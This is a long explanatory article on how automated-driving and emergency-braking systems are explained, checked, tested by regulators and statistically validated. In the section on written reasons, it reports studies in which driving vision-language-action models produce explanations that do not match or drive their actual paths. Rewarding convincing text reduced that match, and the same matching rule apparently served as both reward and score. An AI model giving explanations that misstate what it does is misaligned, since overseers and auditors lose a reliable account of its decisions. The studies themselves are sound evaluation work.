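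Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, because newer rivals hope that end-to-end models will let them catch up quickly. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warns that even the largest AI models still hallucinate. Still, Waymo's design shows that a system trained end to end can also provide a readable list of objects.

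### Maps of objects

InterFuser, a 2022 research network by Shao and colleagues, is an early example of that combination. It produces a readable object map by dividing the road ahead into cells of one square metre. For each cell, it estimates the probability that the cell contains an object, along with the object's size, heading and speed.

A written rule decides which objects count. A cell passes if its probability exceeds a high threshold, or if it exceeds a lower threshold and is higher than in all the surrounding cells. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.3, and the network is unsure of the lorry's exact position, so three neighbouring cells have probabilities of 0.32, 0.40 and 0.31. None reaches 0.5, but the middle cell passes the second test, so the lorry counts once. With a single threshold of 0.3, it would have counted three times.

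The controller sets the car's maximum speed by extrapolating each object's recent motion and calculating how far the car can safely travel.

The map is weak evidence of how the network chose the path, because the network computes the two with separate output layers. A lorry can appear on the map without having influenced the path, and the path can avoid a lorry that the map doesn't show. In InterFuser the map matters because the controller uses it to set the speed. If a developer only displayed the map, it could be accurate and still do little to explain why the car braked.

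### Written reasons

Some newer models, called vision-language-action models, write a short explanation, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk," before they produce a path. NVIDIA promotes its Alpamayo models as a way for engineers to "audit exactly why an AI made a specific driving decision". That works only if the explanation matches the path and helps determine it.

NVIDIA measured the match itself. A program reduced each path to simple actions, such as slowing down or steering left, and compared them with the action in the text. A pair scored 1 if both speed and direction agreed and 0 otherwise. The table shows how a small version of Alpamayo-R1 performed after different kinds of training:

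| Training | Quality of the text (0 to 5) | Match between text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safe paths | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding good text alone made the explanations more convincing but less accurate about what the car was going to do. Rewarding explanations that matched the car's actions corrected this, although NVIDIA appears to have used the same matching rule for the reward and the score, which makes a high score more likely. Close encounters fell substantially only when NVIDIA added a separate reward for safety.

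An independent study found much weaker links. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text that four models had written and had each model produce a new path from the same images. Any change of wording can disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shift of the path in metres:

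| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Giving ORION the opposite decision moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to the meaning, but rewriting its decision still had only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

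Manalu and colleagues then checked, without changing the text, whether a model that announced a move to the left or right ended up on that side. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, about what chance would give. The median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths were only 1 cm apart. Bends in the road could explain some of the mismatches, because a car that moves right within its lane on a left-hand bend still ends up further left. But bends should affect both groups of paths alike, so the two groups would still end in different places on average if the model acted on its text.

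The two tests rank the models in opposite orders. AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but changing the text has little effect on the path, so both probably come from the same images and route instructions. Alpamayo-1.5's path changes the most when its text is edited, but the text poorly predicts the path's direction. An auditor who ran only one test could place too much trust in the model that did better on it. The direction test covers only steering, so it does not show how often a model brakes when its text includes a plan to stop.

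The explanations did respond to the scene. When the researchers erased an object that a model had named, such as a stopped lorry, the new text no longer mentioned it. But the path did not always change with the text. In one case the text changed from "nudge right" to "nudge left" while the path stayed almost the same.

Written reasons may also disappear from production cars because they take time to generate. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion*, Alpamayo serves as a teacher for smaller production networks and does not run directly in vehicles. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a faster model may gain the better driving without a faithful link between its reasoning and its actions. The model in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) reasons in internal numbers instead of words, so an auditor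 has no text to read.

### A checker that can brake

A developer can also leave the planner unexplained and add a second, simpler program that checks each path before the car follows it. The checker uses the proposed path, the car's speed, and the positions and speeds of nearby objects. If the path keeps a safe distance from all of them, the car follows it; otherwise, the checker brakes.

Researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a formula for the safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call the approach Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For a car at speed *v* behind a vehicle at speed *u*, the smallest safe gap is

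*d* = *v·ρ* + *a·ρ*²/2 + (*v* + *a·ρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*

or zero if the result is negative. The rule assumes the worst during the response time *ρ*, namely that the car behind is still accelerating at *a*. After that it brakes at *b* or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at *c* at most. When the gap falls below *d*, the car has to respond by braking.

For the stationary lorry, *u* is zero. With the full delay of 0.59 s from the Stellantis figures, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking at 8 m/s², the safe gap at 20 m/s is 40.2 m. A car that holds its speed during the delay needs only 36.8 m to stop. The checker therefore intervenes 3.4 m, or 0.17 s, before the last point at which the car could still stop in time, regardless of how the planner chose its path.

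The formula's inventors acknowledge that it has limits. A car boxed in by traffic cannot prevent others from hitting it, so the formula is meant only to keep the car from causing a crash. The result also depends on the values an engineer chooses. If the engineer sets the assumed braking to only 5 m/s², as on a slippery road, the safe gap to the lorry grows to 57 m, and the car at 50 m is already too close.

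Waymo's validation layer is more complex. Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws using techniques that include reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. If any learned part can block or allow a path, an auditor has to examine that part as well as the planner.

### When planner and checker share a blind spot

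The safe-distance rule works only for objects on the checker's list. If the planner and the checker both get their detections from the same fusion network, and that network misses a lorry, the planner drives on and the checker approves the path. The same happens if the network wrongly places the lorry in the next lane.

Smaller errors use up the margin. If the network places the lorry 3 m too far away, the checker brakes when the true gap is 37.2 m, and the car still stops in time. If the error is 5 m, the checker brakes at 35.2 m and the car hits the lorry at about 18 km/h.

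Waymo calls its validation layer independent but says that the model that generates the paths also supplies signals for checking them. Neither of its two articles describes a second detector for the checker. Without one, the layer can catch a path that runs into a detected lorry but may have no way to catch a path that runs into a lorry the model missed. Kani describes NVIDIA's safety stack as redundant in both sensing and planning, which would also protect against missed objects, unless both sets of detections miss the same one.

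In Munich, Pan and colleagues tested a back-up brake that avoids a learned blind spot by grouping raw lidar points without a neural network. It treats any sufficiently large group of points in the corridor as an obstacle, so it does not need to recognise a lorry. But such a brake has no learned way to tell a solid object from dense snow.

### Unfamiliar input and disagreeing sensors

A checker can also monitor the input itself. One common method records the typical values of a network's features in training and measures how far a new scene lies from them. For two features that vary independently, with averages *m* and typical spreads *s*, the distance is

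*D* = √[((*x*₁ − *m*₁)/*s*₁)² + ((*x*₂ − *m*₂)/*s*₂)²]

Suppose the first feature averages 10 with a spread of 2, and the second averages 5 with a spread of 1. An overturned lorry produces values of 16 and 9, which are 3 and 4 spreads from the averages, so *D* is 5. If ordinary scenes rarely exceed 3, the monitor raises an alarm. Other monitors, including the input filter in the research brake SMIRK, use a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images, and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning.

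However, unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error. A network may detect the overturned lorry correctly and miss an ordinary one that lies well within the usual range. A system that processes ten frames a second will also raise 36 false alarms an hour if one in a thousand ordinary frames exceeds the limit. Raising the limit until only one in a million exceeds it cuts this to one false alarm in about 28 hours, but lets more of the unusual scenes through.

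An alarm is of little use in the last two seconds before a crash. If it sounds when the lorry is 50 m away, a driver who takes 1.5 s to react brakes too late to avoid a collision. These monitors are better suited to conditions that last, such as a dirty lens or low sun, when the car has time to slow down or hand control to the driver, though even that is difficult. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system fails to detect that glare or another problem has degraded its cameras, or fails to warn the driver properly, according to the European Transport Safety Council's letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*.

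Comparing sensors catches some faults that a monitor of familiarity misses. Suppose a camera detector and a radar detector each miss a real obstacle in 5% of frames and report a false one in 0.1%, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for braking | Real obstacle missed | False obstacle accepted |
|---|---|---|
| either detector reports an object | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| both detectors report an object | 9.75% | 0.0001% |

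Neither rule reduces both misses and false alarms. A car could slow gently when one detector reports an object and brake hard when both do. The figures are illustrative. If the detectors tend to make errors at the same time, the first rule would miss more obstacles and the second would accept more false ones. Tesla, NVIDIA and Waymo give no miss or false-alarm rates for their checkers or input monitors in the documents cited here, so outsiders cannot tell how each company balances the two.

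### Does a sensitive checker do more harm than good?

A checker that reacts early enough to help will sometimes brake unnecessarily. This can easily happen with the safe-distance formula. For two cars both travelling at 20 m/s, the formula gives a minimum gap of 15.2 m if the car behind can brake at 8 m/s², and 32 m if it can brake at only 5 m/s². If the car behind is following at 20 m, as many do in dense traffic, the checker would not brake under the first setting but would brake at once under the second.

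The problem grows as the planner improves. Suppose the planner misses one hazard every 100,000 km, and the checker catches 90% of the missed hazards but also brakes needlessly twice over the same distance. The checker then produces about two false activations for each useful one. If the planner improves to miss a tenth as many hazards and the checker stays the same, the ratio rises to about 22 to one.

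That can still be worthwhile, because a false activation usually does less harm than a missed crash. With 22 false activations for each crash prevented, the checker prevents more crashes than it causes as long as fewer than about 4.5% of the false activations lead to a crash of similar severity. The checker is most worthwhile in a driverless car, where no one can correct the planner.

A graded response makes the trade-off easier. Slowing at 2 m/s² for half a second takes only 3.6 km/h off the car's speed, which a following driver can usually cope with. The car then needs 33.8 m to stop instead of 36.8 m. The checker can begin this gentle braking on weak evidence and save full braking for the last few metres in which the car can still stop in time.

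Tesla, by contrast, announced a software version in September 2026 that lets the end-to-end system take over from a human driver and steer when AEB "may not be enough", according to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*. Steering could avoid a lorry that the car can no longer stop for. But the complex planner then overrides the driver, and a false activation could steer the car into the next lane or off the road.

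## Track tests, and what crashes and recalls have shown

Regulators and rating bodies test automatic emergency braking (AEB) by observing how the car behaves, without examining how the system decides. A laboratory puts a soft dummy car or a mannequin on a test track, drives a car at it, usually with robots at the controls, and records whether the car stops. The test is the same whether a fusion network, an end-to-end model or a hand-written rule makes the decision. When AEB fails on the road, investigators also rely on evidence of how the car behaved, often with much less data.

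### What a car has to do on the track

NHTSA issued the US standard, FMVSS 127, in 2024. Carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA can buy any model and test it. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires a car to stop short of a stationary dummy car from any speed between 10 and 80 km/h, without help from a driver. In a second test, at 70 to 100 km/h, a test driver or robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), and AEB must add enough braking to avoid the dummy. Other tests use a dummy car moving at 20 km/h or braking.

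In NHTSA's pedestrian tests, a car fails if it makes any contact with the mannequin. An adult mannequin crosses the road, stands in it or walks ahead of the car. The top speed in these tests ranges from 55 to 65 km/h. NHTSA runs most of them both in daylight and in near-total darkness, where it tests low and high beams separately. In another test, run only in daylight, a child mannequin steps out from behind two parked cars as the test car approaches at up to 50 km/h.

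Europe and many countries elsewhere use UN Regulation 152, under which an authority must approve a model before it goes on sale. The regulation is more lenient in that a car approaching a stationary vehicle at 60 km/h may hit it at up to 35 km/h, although the car must avoid contact at lower approach speeds.

Euro NCAP publishes ratings for buyers and has no power to keep a car off the market. Its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) covers more types of collision than either regulation, including those in which a car turns across the path of an oncoming motorcycle. It gives partial marks if the car slows before impact. In a run that starts at 60 km/h, a car that hits the stationary dummy at 10 km/h or less earns three-quarters of the marks, and one that hits it at more than 30 km/h earns none.

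| | FMVSS 127 | UN Regulation 152 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 10–80 km/h, or 100 with some driver braking | 10–60 km/h | 10–80 km/h; from 60, the maker may rely on a warning and a braking driver |
| Pedestrians | up to 65 km/h, daylight and dark | 20–60 km/h, daylight | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Two-wheelers | none | bicycles | bicycles and motorcycles |
| Result required | no contact | no contact at lower speeds, limited impact speed above | points according to impact speed or avoidance |
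| False activations | two track tests | mainly the maker's evidence | the maker's evidence, in some cases |

The track tests do not examine the network itself. Under UN Regulation 152, the approval authority reviews the maker's documents on how the electronics work and what happens when they fail, but it does not inspect trained values or training data. NHTSA says its standard does not specify when or how hard a car must brake, as long as the car avoids contact.

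The example car's speed of 72 km/h is within the US test range, but the test is easier than the example. Each run against a stationary target starts five seconds before the expected impact, or 100 m away at this speed. The car needs 25 m to brake, so the system has 3.75 s before the brakes must take hold, three times as long as it has in the example when the lorry is 50 m away. The test target is also a car rather than a lorry. IIHS added a semitrailer and a motorcycle to its test in 2024, but for the semitrailer it scores only the warning.

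Test conditions are also better than those in many crashes. FMVSS 127 requires a dry road, clean sensors and no rain or fog, and it rules out driving towards a low sun. No other object may stand within 7.4 m of the car's path unless the test calls for it. According to NHTSA, 28% of fatal rear-end crashes happen outside clear weather and about half happen outside daylight. All the US tests with a dummy car take place by day. The pedestrian tests are closer to real conditions because they include darkness, when 77% of pedestrian deaths happen.

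### Two tests for false activations

FMVSS 127 has two false-activation tests, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches at road works, to check whether the system mistakes a flat metal object for an obstacle. In the other, the car passes between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 m apart, to check whether the system can tell which objects are in its path.

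A car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more to its deceleration, so it can brake lightly and still pass. One second of unnecessary braking at 0.24 g slows the car by about 8.5 km/h. Drivers behind can usually cope with that, and cars still fail for the hard braking that causes most of the danger.

The standard forbids any overhead structure on the test route, so these tests don't include bridges or overhead signs, which conventional radar has trouble telling from stopped vehicles. NHTSA acknowledges that the two tests are not comprehensive and says it chose them because they represent the most common situations and known engineering problems.

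The track tests are also far too short to measure how often a car brakes falsely. A run lasts about five seconds and covers 111 m, so a hundred runs add up to only 11 km. NHTSA considered documentation of the maker's development process and a requirement to store data as alternatives, but included neither in the standard.

In Euro NCAP's head-on tests, a car whose braking cuts its speed by more than 35 km/h earns its marks only if the maker submits a dossier of its own evidence that false activations are rare in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this with track scenarios in which the car should not brake.

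### Predictions and random checks

Euro NCAP defines too many combinations of speed and position to test them all. For a stationary target car, the grid has 56 cells, combining eight speeds with seven positions of the target across the test car's front. The carmaker predicts the result for each cell, and the laboratory then tests three randomly chosen cells from the main part of the grid and two from the harder part.

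If the maker predicts the car's results without simulations to support them, and the car meets the prediction in only one of the three main runs, the car loses all its points for that part of the scenario. But if a fifth of the predictions are wrong, three runs chosen at random will miss all the wrong ones about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

The 2026 protocol also gives points for robustness. For some variations, such as a target at a slight angle or a human driver instead of a steering robot, the laboratory picks one at random and repeats the runs with it. If the car does worse than predicted, it loses the credit for that variation.

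Euro NCAP checks the variations that matter most for a trained detector much less strictly. These include targets with an unusual shape or colour, lorries in place of cars, rain, fog, dirt on the sensors and glare from a low sun. For all of these, Euro NCAP accepts field data from the maker, and its protocol has no verification test. Euro NCAP may ask for a test of some other variations, including darkness, headlamp glare and cluttered streets.

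These variations also add little to the score. Robustness accounts for 6 of the 60 points for frontal collisions. In the stationary-car scenario, eight variations share 0.15 points, so showing that the system works in bad weather earns about 0.02 points. A maker would therefore gain almost nothing in the ratings by improving a detector that struggles in fog.

The protocol also now uses a driver-facing camera, which can give some indication of whether the driver has noticed the hazard. Euro NCAP lets a car warn an attentive driver later and, in the harder part of some grids, not intervene at all. The car has to return to its normal settings within a second if the driver monitoring stops working. The change should reduce unwanted braking, but it makes AEB depend on a second detector that has to recognise inattention.

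### The dispute over the US deadline

FMVSS 127 has been adopted, but carmakers do not have to comply yet. Large manufacturers have until 1 September 2029, and small ones until 2030. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending both deadlines by two years, to 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers and 2032 for small ones. The proposal is not final, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* can be read to mean that it is. The public has 60 days from publication in the Federal Register to comment.

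NHTSA based the proposal on preliminary tests of model-year 2025 cars. The cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The announcement gives no pass rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often or how badly most cars failed. NHTSA also asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, and proposed a procedure for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions.

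Two years earlier, NHTSA had been more optimistic. It cited IIHS tests against a stationary car at 70 km/h, in which the share of vehicles that avoided contact in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. In NHTSA's own 2023 tests, one model avoided every collision except in three of the five tests with a braking vehicle ahead, where it made contact at about 5 km/h or less. NHTSA argued that if a car not designed for the standard came so close to meeting it, the industry could comply by 2029.

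The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replied that one car passing some of the time does not show that a whole fleet can pass. It called the requirement to stop from up to 100 km/h "practically impossible with available technology", Shepardson reported for Reuters. In January 2025 the Alliance sued to block the rule. The new administration delayed the effective date of the rule's latest amendments so that it could review them.

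Much of the disagreement concerns consistency. Carmakers had asked for a standard that a car could meet by, for instance, avoiding contact in five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused. A car that avoids the target in 95% of runs would pass the five-out-of-seven test 99.6% of the time, but it would have only a 60% chance of getting through ten runs without contact. FMVSS 127 sets no limit on the number of runs. Small variations in timing can cause a failure. The Alliance cited NHTSA research in which the moment of braking varied by at least 0.15 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3 m.

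The industry warned that avoiding all contact means more false activations. To support this, the Alliance calculated that in one version of the test with a hidden child, the car has to respond within 0.35 s, faster than a human driver behind it could react. Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h, which NHTSA estimated would lead to one more pedestrian death and about 2,200 more minor pedestrian injuries a year.

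In 2024 NHTSA said that warnings of more false activations were largely speculative, because no carmaker had supplied data showing an increase. The agency had no such data either, and its cost-benefit analysis assumed that false activations would stay as frequent as in existing cars. It thought the benefits, estimated at 17 to 21 times the costs, would still exceed the costs if that assumption was wrong. The ratio makes that plausible, but it doesn't measure how many rear-end crashes a more sensitive system would cause. The 2026 request for data is an attempt to get the missing evidence.

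Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because carmakers had more than five years to prepare and 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB. The group also finds it inconsistent for the government to give ordinary cars more time while speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

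The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers are ready, because many of those systems have only had to meet a much lower standard. According to IIHS, AEB meets the 2016 voluntary pledge if it slows the car by 10 mph in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car can therefore meet the pledge even if it hits a stopped vehicle at 15 mph in the 25 mph test. NHTSA has also postponed its updated AEB ratings, which include a new pedestrian test, from model year 2026 to 2027, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

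### How many crashes AEB prevents

Crash statistics are better evidence of benefit than track tests because they cover real roads and drivers. The PARTS study combined carmakers' records of which cars had AEB with police crash reports from several states. It found that AEB roughly halved rear-end crashes but cut crashes with people outside a vehicle by only 9%.

Cars with AEB may cover more miles or have more careful drivers, so researchers cannot rely on crash totals alone. They often use crashes that AEB should not affect as a measure of exposure. In an invented example, cars without AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 600 times and were struck from behind 1,000 times. Cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead 300 times and were also struck from behind 1,000 times. The ratio of the first kind of crash to the second falls from 0.6 to 0.3, so AEB is estimated to reduce crashes into the vehicle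 ahead by 50%.

This method can hide the harm from false activations. If unnecessary braking caused the cars with AEB to be struck from behind another 100 times, their ratio would fall to 300/1,100, or 0.27, and the estimated reduction would rise to 55% despite the extra crashes. Researchers can avoid this by using a different comparison group or by studying crashes in which the car is struck from behind separately.

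Estimates for pedestrians vary more. NHTSA cites 2022 IIHS research that found a 25 to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, about three times the PARTS figure. The numbers are not directly comparable because PARTS also counted cyclists and others outside a vehicle, and the two studies covered different cars. The IIHS study found no reduction in the dark on roads without street lighting, which is a serious weakness because most pedestrian deaths happen at night.

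AEB also helps less with vehicles that look different from a car. In another study, IIHS researchers found that warning and braking systems reduced rear-end crashes by 53% when the vehicle ahead was a car, 41% when it was a motorcycle and 38% when it was a medium or heavy lorry. Cars are the standard track target and by far the most common vehicles on the road, so the difference may come from the tests or the training data. It may also come from the sensors, and these figures cannot separate the causes.

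NHTSA expects the full standard to save at least 362 lives and prevent about 24,000 injuries a year. It based this forecast on track results and past crashes, whereas the PARTS and IIHS figures measure the effects of systems already on the road.

### What investigators can learn from a car

NHTSA deals with most false activations through its power to investigate defects and have manufacturers recall cars. The agency argues that the causes vary too much for a fixed test, and that an investigation can consider all the facts of a case. How much the agency can learn depends on what the car recorded.

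Most US cars have an event data recorder, which stores speed, braking and a few other signals from the seconds before a crash. It keeps no camera images, radar data or confidence scores. It saves data only if an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by about 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Braking at 8 m/s² changes the speed by only 4.3 km/h in that time, so the recorder saves nothing from a false activation that does not end in a crash.

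In 2022 NHTSA began investigating complaints that Honda Accords and CR-Vs braked hard for no apparent reason, and by April 2024 the inquiry covered about three million cars. Honda suggested that some owners had misunderstood the system's limits. A complaint records what the driver noticed, but it cannot show whether the software had detected a real obstacle, a bridge or nothing.

Carmakers that collect data remotely can find a cause much faster. In October 2021, soon after Tesla released a new test version of Full Self-Driving to customers, drivers reported false warnings and braking. In its recall report, which covered 11,704 cars, Tesla traced the fault to a software change that could interrupt communication between two chips when the car woke from standby. The neural networks that processed video then ran less regularly and sometimes produced wrong speed estimates for nearby vehicles,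 which could trigger AEB. Tesla switched off AEB in the affected cars within hours and sent corrected software the next day.

Tesla's engineers could find this fault because it was in conventional software. The networks gave wrong speeds because their input arrived irregularly, and restoring communication between the chips fixed this without retraining. If the trained values had been at fault, the engineers would have seen the wrong speeds in the logs but found no faulty line of code to correct.

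In October 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into missed objects after four crashes with Tesla's Full Self-Driving in glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The inquiry concerns whether the system detects when its cameras are degraded and warns the driver. Engineers can investigate a late warning more easily than a network's failure to detect a particular pedestrian, because they can compare the recorded images with the time of the warning.

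Driverless cars record far more, but the company holds the data. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after at least 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, none of which injured anyone. NHTSA had been investigating since 2024, and Waymo had installed new software in its cars by the end of that year. A thin chain across a driveway returns few lidar points and covers few pixels, so it is plausibly hard for any detector to spot. The public learned from the recall which obstacles were involved and which software versions had the fault, but little about how the detector or the planner had failed or what had changed in either.

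Crash data can also show that a system braked correctly but too late to avoid a collision. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. Assuming a deceleration of 8 m/s², it needed less than half a metre more to stop, and braking 0.06 s earlier would have provided that distance.

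Waymo said that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison assumes that both drivers start at the same speed. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. If it should have been going more slowly, the error came before the emergency and would not show up in a log of the braking decision alone.

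After the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB had enough access to reconstruct each change in the system's classification. Investigators rarely get that much access. In most recalls, the manufacturer diagnoses the fault, writes the correction and decides how much to publish.

### What a fixed set of tests can show

Track tests check the whole car, including its brakes and tyres, and do not depend on the maker's explanation of its software. A failure is strong evidence of a problem. Tests also push carmakers to improve, as the rise in IIHS results between 2023 and 2024 suggests.

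Track-test results are harder to generalise for a trained detector than for brakes. If a car brakes to a stop in 17 m from 60 km/h and in 31 m from 80 km/h, an engineer can calculate its braking distance from 70 km/h. No comparable law lets the engineer predict a detector's response to a road worker in a reflective jacket from its response to a mannequin in dark trousers.

IIHS tested this difference in a study published in January 2025. Three 2023 models drove at 25 mph towards a mannequin crossing the road in the dark, with and without street lighting. The mannequin wore black clothes, a reflective jacket or reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84% of all runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one run. Reflective clothing, which helps drivers see a person, made the mannequin harder for the Honda and Mazda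 systems to detect, and both cars often did not slow at all for the reflective strips.

The study shows that a small change to a standard target can reverse the result, but it tested only three cars and doesn't show whether the camera, the network or the braking rule was responsible.

Laboratories use mannequins and dummy cars built to published specifications, so a developer can buy the same ones and record them for its training data. The network could then learn details that real pedestrians do not share, such as the mannequin's outline or the way its legs swing. Randomly varying speeds and positions would not reveal this, because the target stays the same. A laboratory could keep some clothing, shapes and backgrounds secret and replace them every year, much as researchers test a network on recordings it has never seen. Carmakers would object that they cannot certify a car against requirements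 they do not know. This is a stronger argument against a secret legal standard than against a secret part of a consumer rating.

A test result also applies only to the software version tested. Tesla's 2021 fault was introduced by a software update, and retraining a network can change more than its developers intended. Repeating the track tests after each update would catch a system that no longer recognises the standard mannequin, but could easily miss one that had started to brake for bridges.

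## Estimating rare failure rates, and whether sensors fail independently

A car that passes every track test may still miss an obstacle once in a million kilometres. Track runs are far too short to measure such a low rate, so developers need long drives or large sets of recordings. The amount of data they need depends on the failure rate they want to claim.

### How much failure-free driving a claim needs

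Suppose a system fails at random, with probability *p* in each kilometre. The chance that it gets through *n* kilometres without a failure is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the developer has to drive far enough that a system failing at exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting through by luck. Setting *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> to 0.05 gives

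*n* = −ln(0.05)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*

Supporting a claim of less than one failure per million kilometres at 95% confidence therefore requires three million kilometres without a failure. A system that fails once per million kilometres on average still has a 37% chance of covering one million without failing, so that distance is not enough. The required distance rises to 4.6 million kilometres at 99% confidence and 9.2 million at 99.99%.

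The developer can also plan a test that allows one failure, which takes 4.7/*p*, but must decide this beforehand. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) warns against extending a test after a failure. Suppose a developer plans to drive 3/*p*, sees one failure and continues to 4.7/*p*. A system exactly at the limit then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing by luck from 5% to 7.6%.

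The calculation assumes that the test roads resemble the roads the cars will use and that the software stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing a single line of the planning code means restarting the tests, because the change could have introduced a new failure.

For false activations in cars with a driver, the required test distances can be manageable. ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even when no component is broken, gives an example in which AEB may brake falsely no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If drivers caused one every million kilometres (an invented figure), the developer would have to drive three million kilometres without a false activation. This limit is strict, since most false activations do not end in a crash. If one in 20 did, the permitted rate would be 20 times higher and 150,000 kilometres would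 be enough, but someone would first have to establish the one-in-20 figure. Betschinske and colleagues compared ten ways of shortening such tests and found that all had gaps or other serious weaknesses and none could fully replace driving on real roads.

### Fatal crashes and trillions of frames

Fatal crashes are much rarer. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) starts from Germany's 2019 rate of 4.0 road deaths per billion kilometres, or one every 250 million km. To show that a driverless car is at least this safe, a developer would need 750 million km without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would take 17 years to cover that distance. Showing that the car is ten times safer would take them about 170 years.

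Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 200 million miles (320 million km) by 2026, less than half of the 750 million km, and Waymo changed the software during that time. Injuries are much more common than deaths, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a claim about injuries needs roughly a hundredth of the data. A fleet with Waymo's mileage can therefore provide good evidence about injuries but only weak evidence about deaths.

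A developer who tests the detector on recordings also needs labels that show what was really on the road. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled frames it would take to show that a detector is safe enough:

| Assumption | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Human driving per fatal crash | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
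| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| How many times safer than a human | 10 | 100 |
| Share of the acceptable risk left for perception errors | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| **Labelled frames needed** | **1.5 trillion** | **23,000 trillion** |

The lower estimate of 250 million km, at one frame every 10 m, comes to 25 billion frames. Multiplying by 3 for confidence, by 10 for extra safety and by 2 for the share of risk gives 1.5 trillion frames. Labelling them by hand, at five minutes per frame and the German minimum wage, would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

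The estimates differ by a factor of 15,000, mostly because of values that Gottschalk and colleagues describe as ad hoc. Their method is also strict, since it includes every stretch of empty road to avoid assuming in advance which scenes are harmless.

Many detection errors are harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) cites earlier work which stressed that not every perception error leads to a collision. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written at the chipmaker Intel, proposes counting an error only if it makes the car break a rule such as keeping a safe distance. Missing the lorry in one frame out of 60 would not usually count. Counting fewer errors makes the test easier to pass but does not shorten it. Supporting a claim of less than one dangerous failure per billion kilometres still requires a test of three billion kilometres.

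### Mobileye's shortcut

In Mobileye's 2017 safety model, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed a way to avoid driving these distances. They wanted a driverless car to make a dangerous sensing error at most once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), which would take more than a billion hours of driving to test directly. They proposed building three sensing systems on different technologies, testing each one separately, and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

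The majority misses a danger only if at least two systems miss it. The probability of this is at most the sum over the three possible pairs:

P(majority misses) ≤ P(1 and 2 miss) + P(1 and 3 miss) + P(2 and 3 miss)

The argument then needs a condition on each pair. For systems *i* and *j*, it is

P(*i* and *j* both miss) ≤ *c* · P(*i* misses) · P(*j* misses)

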